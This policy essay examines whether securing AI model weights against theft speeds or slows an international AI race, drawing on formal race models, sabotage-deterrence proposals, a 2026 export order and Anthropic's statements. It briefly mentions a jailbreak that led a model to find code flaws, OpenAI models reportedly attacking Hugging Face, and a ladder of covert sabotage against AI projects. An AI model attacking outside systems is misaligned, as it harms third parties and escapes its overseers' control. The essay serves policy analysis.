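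But learning about a rival's progress can also start a race. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. About four months later, the United States launched its own satellite. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without provoking its rivals into a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that states tend to relax when they learn the gap is wide and to compete harder when they learn it is small.

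The comparison with missiles is also imperfect, because a country that steals a model gets the model itself, while counting a rival's missiles provides only information. If the stolen model can do AI research, it helps the thief build a better one. The theft may also alarm the victim, even if the information reassures the thief.

A state could learn much of the same without copying the weights, by spying on things such as a developer's test results or internal messages. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which proposes deterring a race through the threat of sabotage, says that one unknown flaw in iPhones or the messaging service Slack would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Securing only the weights would not stop this spying, but SL5 would prevent much of it because it also isolates the people and networks around the weights.

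The leader could also let its rival query its best model without handing over the weights, if equipment like that proposed for verifying compliance with agreements could prove the model was genuine.

### Formal models of races

Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models of such races. Most of these models leave out weight theft but include factors that theft would change.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first, and its AI is safe with probability s. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the teams' "enmity", and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

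When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, or 1 if that is lower, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. The second team could catch up by cutting its safety to s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth s − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e. If the leader chose a higher s, the second team would do better to cut its safety and overtake.

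Both effects of weight security fit into this formula. Security protects the lead, which raises Δ and makes the leader safer. It also makes losing worse, which raises e and makes the leader less safe. Suppose that without security Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, so s is 0.6. If security raises the lead to 0.4 and enmity to 0.6, safety improves to 0.67. If it raises the lead to 0.4 but enmity to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44. Security helps only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. (The numbers are illustrative.)

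#### Knowing a rival's strength

Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that more information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities from 0 to 2, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both. With half the enmity and capabilities from 0 to 0.5, the chance is 78% if each knows only its own and 67% if each knows both. Learning about a rival therefore reduces the danger when the two sides are less hostile and cutting corners matters more than capability.

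In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck through a number m, called decisiveness, so that a lead of k multiplies the odds of winning by e^(mk), where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. When m is 6, a lead of 0.5, half the range of safety, gives odds of about 20 to 1. For less decisive races, this result supports the view that spying can calm rivals.

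Emery-Xu and colleagues count successful espionage as one way for capabilities to become public. But a spy who steals weights also changes the capabilities, which they hold fixed in their model. The theft brings the two sides closer together, and the race is most dangerous when both know they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues also find a race more dangerous when the loser's safety matters as well as the winner's, as it would if both ran the same risky AI model.

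*Safety Not Guaranteed* reaches the related conclusion that when rivals are moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Stealing weights is a quick way to catch up, so by this reasoning securing them would prevent some dangerous use.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that participants who fell behind in a simplified race chose unsafe development more often. If governments behave the same way, a secure American lead could make China less careful, though volunteers in an experiment don't face the consequences that a government would.

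#### Hidden progress

Secrecy also makes it harder for rival developers to trust each other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each pause or race, and that share the risk of a disaster if they get too far ahead of safety research. Fear of disaster can persuade both to slow down without an agreement. This is harder if each firm can hide its internal models for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

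Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), looks at firms that find out only after a delay that a rival has stopped racing. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, since neither can expect the other to notice in time if it stops. Shortening the delay doesn't always help, because when firms trust each other only moderately, it can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

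These findings count against secrecy about capabilities, not against guarding the weights, because a developer could make its weights very hard to steal and still tell its rivals what its best internal model can do.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows why a country that pauses needs both secure weights and a way to see what its rival is doing. The pause is safe if the country can detect cheating and respond before its rival catches up. Suppose the rival is 12 months behind, and the country needs four months to detect cheating and three to respond. It has five months to spare. If the rival steals weights that put it only two months behind, it can catch up before the country detects any cheating. If secrecy on the rival's side lengthens detection to ten months, the country responds after 13 months, a month too late.

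#### If nobody could get ahead

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers a world in which no developer can keep an advantage. Three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each decides how much computing power to use for research. A catastrophe at any one company ruins all three, but arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

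A company stops slowing down when another month of delay would reduce the danger by less than Nr + κ(N − 1)π. Gan sets N, the number of companies, at 3; r, the monthly rate at which they discount future gains, at 0.25%; κ, how much each month of head start improves the odds of winning, at 7.5%; and π, the prize's share of everything at stake, at 0.5. These values give a threshold of 8.25% a month. If the companies acted together, the threshold would be 0.25%. They would take 69 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would be 6% instead of 75%.

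Gan finds that if all companies published their findings about capabilities immediately, they would slow to this joint pace even without coordinating, because nobody could get ahead. If theft were perfectly easy, it would have a slightly similar effect, since a head start would be worth less. Halving κ lengthens the race from 18 months to 29 and cuts the chance of catastrophe to 49%. Doubling κ, as very strong security might, shortens the race to less than 15 months and raises the chance of catastrophe to 81%.

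That is probably the best formal argument that security speeds up a race, but theft differs from publication in important ways. Thieves don't publish their own work, may steal only an occasional model, and may be foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan offers it as an illustration, not an estimate.

Theft can also bring new competitors into a race. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing the same resources among more companies increases total speed and the risk of disaster. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies and 75% with three. But if the theft that brought in the third company also made a head start count half as much, the chance would be 49%, slightly lower than without the theft, so stopping it would make little difference.

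### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that countries restrain each other by threatening to disable any AI project that might let one of them dominate the rest. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It claims MAIM is already the default, because large data centres are easy to attack and building them underground could take three to five times as long.

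The proposal includes a ladder of escalation. A country would begin by spying on a rival's staff and offices. It might then steal model weights or secretly disrupt training, for example by making chips fail more often. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or power plants, then physical attacks on them, and finally wider hostilities.

A country that made its data centres invulnerable would undermine this kind of deterrence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) and *Superintelligence Strategy* both compare such measures to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited in a 1972 treaty so that each remained vulnerable. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends formal understandings against fortifying data centres, since even a rumour of it might alarm a country's rivals.

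*Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that developers secure their weights, mainly to keep them from terrorists. At SL3, this aim is compatible with leaving projects open to spying and sabotage by rival states, because SL3 should stop most criminals but still let a capable state in. The two aims conflict at SL5, where the defences that stop a foreign agency from copying weights also make it much harder to spy on a project or corrupt its training.

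SL5 would stop a rival from stealing the weights or secretly slowing the project down, but it wouldn't protect a power plant from a missile. The rival might then feel that it had to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a data centre. If its threat to bomb wasn't believable, the leader would have little reason to hold back.

*Superintelligence Strategy* has a partial answer, which is to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI system could examine a data centre's code and report only whether the owner was building a dangerous new model. The paper calls this "speculative but increasingly plausible". If such inspections worked, a leader could keep its weights secure and still reassure its rivals. Without them, strong security and deterrence by sabotage are hard to combine.

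### What decides the direction

Computing power matters more than either side of this argument usually admits. If the thief has far fewer chips than the leader, stealing a model doesn't let the thief catch up, so the leader keeps most of the benefit of being ahead and isn't forced to rush. Securing the weights would then do little to slow the race or speed it up. The effects are larger if the thief has nearly as many chips as the leader, or if the stolen model helps the thief use its chips much more efficiently.

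If theft would bring the two sides close together, the effect of securing weights depends mainly on how the leader behaves. Security slows the race if the leader uses its protected lead for testing and negotiation, and the rival can see this. It speeds the race up if the leader uses the lead to seek dominance, or if the rival fears this and cannot check. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that being able to check would help except in the most decisive races, and a race to superintelligence might be one of those.

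*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), another race model, assumes two evenly matched players, though it acknowledges that companies and smaller states may also take part. Stealing a model could be a smaller competitor's only way into the race, so weight security might keep it out. By Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' reasoning, excluding that competitor would make the race safer, whatever the effect on the rivalry between the leaders.

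Timing could matter more than the level of security a developer eventually reaches. Suppose an American company with weak security trains a model that makes AI research ten times faster, and China steals it immediately. The US government then locks the company down and races to regain the lead. The Americans now face a faster rival, and the Chinese can't see what the Americans are building. If the government had locked the company down before the theft, the United States would have kept a longer lead and a stronger negotiating position.

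Some people think unprepared developers would have to stop work to install strong security, which would slow the race for a while. That is possible, but a government that had just lost its best model would face great pressure to continue. The pause would also be poorly timed if it came before developers had the models that could help most with safety research.

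## What changes when security is justified as a way to win

People who want to protect an American lead and people who want to prevent a catastrophe can support the same rule against stealing weights, but they start to disagree when someone has to write the details.

| Detail | To protect a lead | To prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use the best models | Citizens and allies | People of any nationality who pass checks for misuse |
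| Who inspects the defences | As few people as possible, all with clearances | Evaluators independent of the developer |
| Who hears about a break-in | The developer's own government | Other developers too, and the public in outline |
| Training methods | Secret | Secret if they add dangerous abilities, shared if they make models safer |
| A rival's weak security | An opportunity | A danger worth helping to fix |

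The last row shows how much the two purposes can differ. If a gang steals a model that can help make a pandemic virus, the danger is much the same whether the developer was American or Chinese. Someone who fears that outcome therefore has a reason to help Chinese companies secure their weights, while someone who wants the United States to win would rather leave those weights exposed so that American spies can inspect them.

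For now there is little to help China secure, because most of the best Chinese models known to outsiders are open. In May 2026 Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, described Chinese developers as moving towards keeping their best models private, although Moonshot has published two very large models since. Helping a rival improve its defences against theft could also help it hide a secret military project.

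### Measures that serve both purposes

Most measures on RAND's lists, such as limits on outgoing data, work the same way whatever the motive. Tracking AI chips can also serve different motives, since it can keep chips from a rival or help inspectors check an agreement with that rival.

Secrecy and outside checks conflict less than the table suggests if some people see more detail than others. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a legislative framework, would give the public and a government agency different amounts of detail, and would give developers a way to report distillation to the agency. The agency could also warn other developers about a new attack method without naming the victim.

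Evaluators are harder to accommodate, because each one is another person a foreign agency could recruit. But they needn't add much risk. Suppose 500 employees already have sensitive access. Ten evaluators would raise that number by 2%. The developer can vet them as it vets its staff, and they can do much of their work without being able to copy the weights.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, combines the two purposes in one set of recommendations. It wants Congress to make it easier to build data centres in America, and the government to use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify them.

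### The June order

The Commerce Department's order of June 12, 2026 shows what can happen when officials use a tool for a purpose it wasn't designed for. In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreigner anywhere, including the company's own foreign staff in the United States, could use its Mythos or Fable models. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

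Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company understood the directive to be a response to a jailbreak someone had shown the government. The jailbreak consisted mainly of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns.

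Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. A 2018 act lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

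Both uses were new. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had also said that using software remotely is not an export. The order covered every foreigner, although the second ground concerns particular countries.

The order's legal grounds concerned foreign spies, but the apparent problem was a jailbreak, which works as well for an American criminal as for a Chinese officer. If Anthropic could have separated its users by nationality, Americans could have kept using the model with its supposed flaw. The order also barred foreign engineers at Anthropic who might have helped fix it. A rule against misuse would have required the company to repair the safeguards or withdraw the model for everyone.

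In the government's defence, Congress had not given it a general power to block a dangerous model, and export law let it act within hours. But an official who uses export law has to present the danger as foreign. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to stop unsafe releases, but thinks it should do so through a transparent process set by statute.

On June 26 Lutnick let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On June 30 the department withdrew the whole order. According to DW, Lutnick wrote that it did so after Anthropic agreed to conditions that included looking for security risks and addressing them proactively. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick's public explanation, which cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks". The condition DW mentions would make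 as much sense if no foreign country were involved.

The order lasted only 18 days, but it set a precedent. A letter to Lutnick published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) called it a significant new use of export powers, and a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* concludes that companies now need to consider whether to check their AI users' nationality. The order did not make the weights harder to steal, because thieves would ignore a licensing requirement.

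### What Anthropic asked for, and why

Anthropic gave different reasons for acting in several major policy statements between May and November 2026. Because the statements came from the same company in the same year, comparing them is a rough way to see how much the reason matters.

The May paper is about winning. It describes two versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its chip controls and stopped distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing uses them for hacking and repression. Anthropic asks for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation (perhaps including a law clarifying that it is illegal), and support for exports of American AI.

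The paper also argues that a close race would be less safe, because companies would feel pressure to release models without proper checks and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Yet the paper's recommendations don't include outside evaluators, incident reports or even a duty to guard weights. The last omission is surprising, because a theft could erase the lead faster than distillation could.

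In June, Amodei did call for such a duty in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework of the same name. He compared advanced models to aircraft, which need independent testing before anyone may fly in them. Developers would have to protect their weights, attack their own defences regularly, work with the government against major threats and report safety incidents promptly. He put these measures under public safety. In a separate part of the essay, on keeping democracies ahead, he proposed a coalition whose members would share chips and deny them to adversaries.

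That month, Anthropic also published a report on AI that builds its own successors, arguing that a slowdown would probably be good if developers in several countries could verify it. Goldstein points out in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the report never mentions China. This is a large omission, because the plan could not work without Chinese developers.

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside every leading developer, then coordinating the pace among democracies, and finally seeking an agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

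But Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*). He also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips and to crack down on smuggling and on the use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. None is specifically about securing weights, although a risk assessment could cover it.

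Anthropic asked for measures against China when it wrote about winning, and for measures that would bind American developers, including itself, when it wrote about catastrophe. This suggests that the justification shaped the requests but doesn't prove it, because the documents had different subjects and a company needn't repeat every request each time. Still, a legislator who had read only the May paper would have had no reason to think Anthropic wanted anyone to inspect its work.

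The two lines of argument overlap on the need for time. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger, and Anthropic wants a lead of the same length by 2028. By Raschka's measure, the best open model, which is Chinese, was only about three months behind in December, so under Amodei's rule developers could not yet slow down as much as he wants. On this view, keeping China from stealing weights gives a careful developer time for alignment research.

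In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States already has more room to slow down than this. Parrack estimates that the country has nine times China's AI computing power, and thinks this advantage matters more than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research, extra chips act as extra researchers, so a country with many more chips can slow down and still recover. The argument is weaker if China pools its chips while American companies compete for theirs, or if export controls fail. If Parrack is right, fear of falling behind is a poor reason to refuse a modest slowdown.

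### Warning of a race while running in it

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but notes that Anthropic is winning the race he warns about. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors expected to hear about a potential market of more than $30 trillion. Karpf writes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces his announcement, in which he accused both of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

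A company can consistently compete in a race and want everyone in it to slow down. A factory owner can support an industry-wide pollution limit without closing the factory, since closing it alone might send customers to a dirtier competitor. Anthropic similarly argues that a careful company has more influence at the front. The argument is coherent, but it would justify almost any speed as long as someone else might go faster.

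Karpf's more practical objection is that Anthropic's proposals would require its competitors to do what it already does. Anthropic's support for them is therefore little evidence of what it would give up, though that doesn't make the proposals bad. The pacing rules are a better test, because the leading company would lose the most from a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent, because many who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the fraudulent energy company Enron, and says that bank supervision works only because governments impose it. The same weakness would affect anyone who audited a developer's weight security at the developer's invitation.

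Other critics think talk of winning creates the danger. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which responds in kind. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* points out that an engineered virus would not stop at the coalition's borders, so rules against it must also cover countries outside the coalition.

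Early reactions from China give these critics some support. The commerce ministry criticised the September essay within days, although the essay also proposed cooperation. That month, Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely read post about feeling forced to join an arms race because other companies would build the same models anyway. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu as especially unwilling to see Anthropic control the most advanced AI. These two reactions are weak evidence of how China as a whole responded, and Beijing might have rejected a friendlier essay too.

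Anthropic, by contrast, believes China will negotiate seriously about safety only if the United States has a large advantage. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, goes further and objects to slowing down at all. The disagreement is about whether a country that is far behind becomes more willing to bargain or more desperate to catch up. The events of 2026 don't settle this question.

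### Guarded projects and concentrated power

Very strong security is expensive and hard to duplicate, so it could leave a few organisations in control of advanced AI. Some people have proposed concentrating it further, in a single Western project under government protection. Aschenbrenner expected something like this, and the House bill on NSA guidance would have had the agency describe such a project.

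A single project would have fewer buildings and employees to protect, and Western companies would no longer race each other. If four separate developers each have a 20% yearly chance of losing their weights, the chance that at least one does is 59%. If they merge and the government helps to cut the chance to 10%, theft becomes much less likely. But every hostile agency would then concentrate on one target, which might push the chance up to 30%. (These figures are invented and only show what the answer depends on.)

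The opponents worry more about whoever controls the project. With several developers, a customer can go elsewhere, an employee can leave for a competitor, and each company has a reason to expose the others' failures. A single project would remove these checks. The isolation and compartmentalisation that stop spies would also keep out journalists, courts and most of the legislature. An insider who saw an abuse might know too little to recognise it, or might be prosecuted for reporting it.

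Amodei shares some of this concern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that he has called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. In the June essay, he wrote that neither governments nor companies could safely have full control of such AI. He warned that a government could use automated drones to carry out unlawful orders that soldiers might refuse, and he suggested giving courts or a legal panel the power to switch such weapons off.

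Supporters of strong security reply that theft gives a copy of the model to a spy agency or a gang rather than returning power to the public, and that these groups are less accountable than almost any company. A developer in a democracy has to obey courts and can lose its customers, while citizens of a country that stole the model get no say in how its spies use it.

This is a good answer to anyone who hopes leaks will keep big developers in check. It doesn't justify having only one project, because several developers could each guard their own weights. Whether smaller developers can afford this depends on how lawmakers divide the cost. Developers could also keep their weights secure and still disclose who is allowed to use their best models.

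The June order shows the danger of relying on a few closed models, even without a merger. A letter to one company cut off everyone who used Fable. A single Western project would let officials cut off access to every leading model at once.

### The case for talking about winning

People who would rather argue from the risk of catastrophe still have reason to welcome the race argument, because it persuades policymakers. As Anthropic notes, the last three presidential administrations have all restricted China's access to advanced chips, and a House committee unanimously approved a bill against distillation. The strictest security requirement in any American AI law is in a defence act. By contrast, California's governor vetoed the safety bill that would have imposed a real security duty.

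The race argument also gives intelligence agencies a reason to share what they know about foreign spies. Defence budgets could pay for secure chips that would protect against criminals and misaligned models as well as spies. Someone who fears a pandemic more than China could reasonably accept this help without sharing the motive.

Safety arguments have had some success, though. Amodei notes that Anthropic supported transparency laws in California and New York and another in Illinois in early 2026. These laws are weaker than the defence act on security but do more to inform the public. Each kind of argument seems to lead to the measures that suit it, so a campaign that relied only on winning the race would probably produce stronger security but less oversight.

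Support that depends on a lead over China can also disappear with that lead. If China caught up, a legislator who had voted for security only to stay ahead might see little reason to keep supporting it, although terrorists would be as dangerous as before. The agencies may also want something in return for their help. Goldstein cites reports that Anthropic had placed about six engineers at the NSA to work on offensive cyber operations rather than on preventing theft.

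### Caution or speed

Anyone who supports weight security because it buys time should want to know how developers use that time. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing, which would mean, uncomfortably, that American developers were using up none of it.

Suppose American developers are 12 months ahead, and better security and chip controls slow their rivals so that in a year they make only as much progress as the Americans make in eight months at full speed. If the Americans keep going at full speed, they will be 16 months ahead a year later. If they slow down and end the year 12 months ahead, they have given up the four months they would have gained. If they end it nine months ahead, they have also given up three months of their original lead.

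A shortage of electricity could shrink a company's lead just as caution would, so a shrinking lead isn't proof of caution. Helpful evidence would include how much computing power the company spends on studying its models' behaviour and how long it waits between training a model and using it for research. In his November essay, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Evaluators inside the company could easily check the dates, and their checks would need to cover models the public never sees.

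The most convincing evidence that a company was using its lead to be more careful would be a delay that cost it money when no incident had forced it to act. OpenAI did pause in August, but that followed a widely known break-in. A stronger case would be a company holding back a profitable model, with its nearest rival still a year behind, because evaluators had found a problem that outsiders could not have discovered. If the company instead shortened its tests while its lead was growing, weight security would only have helped it move faster.
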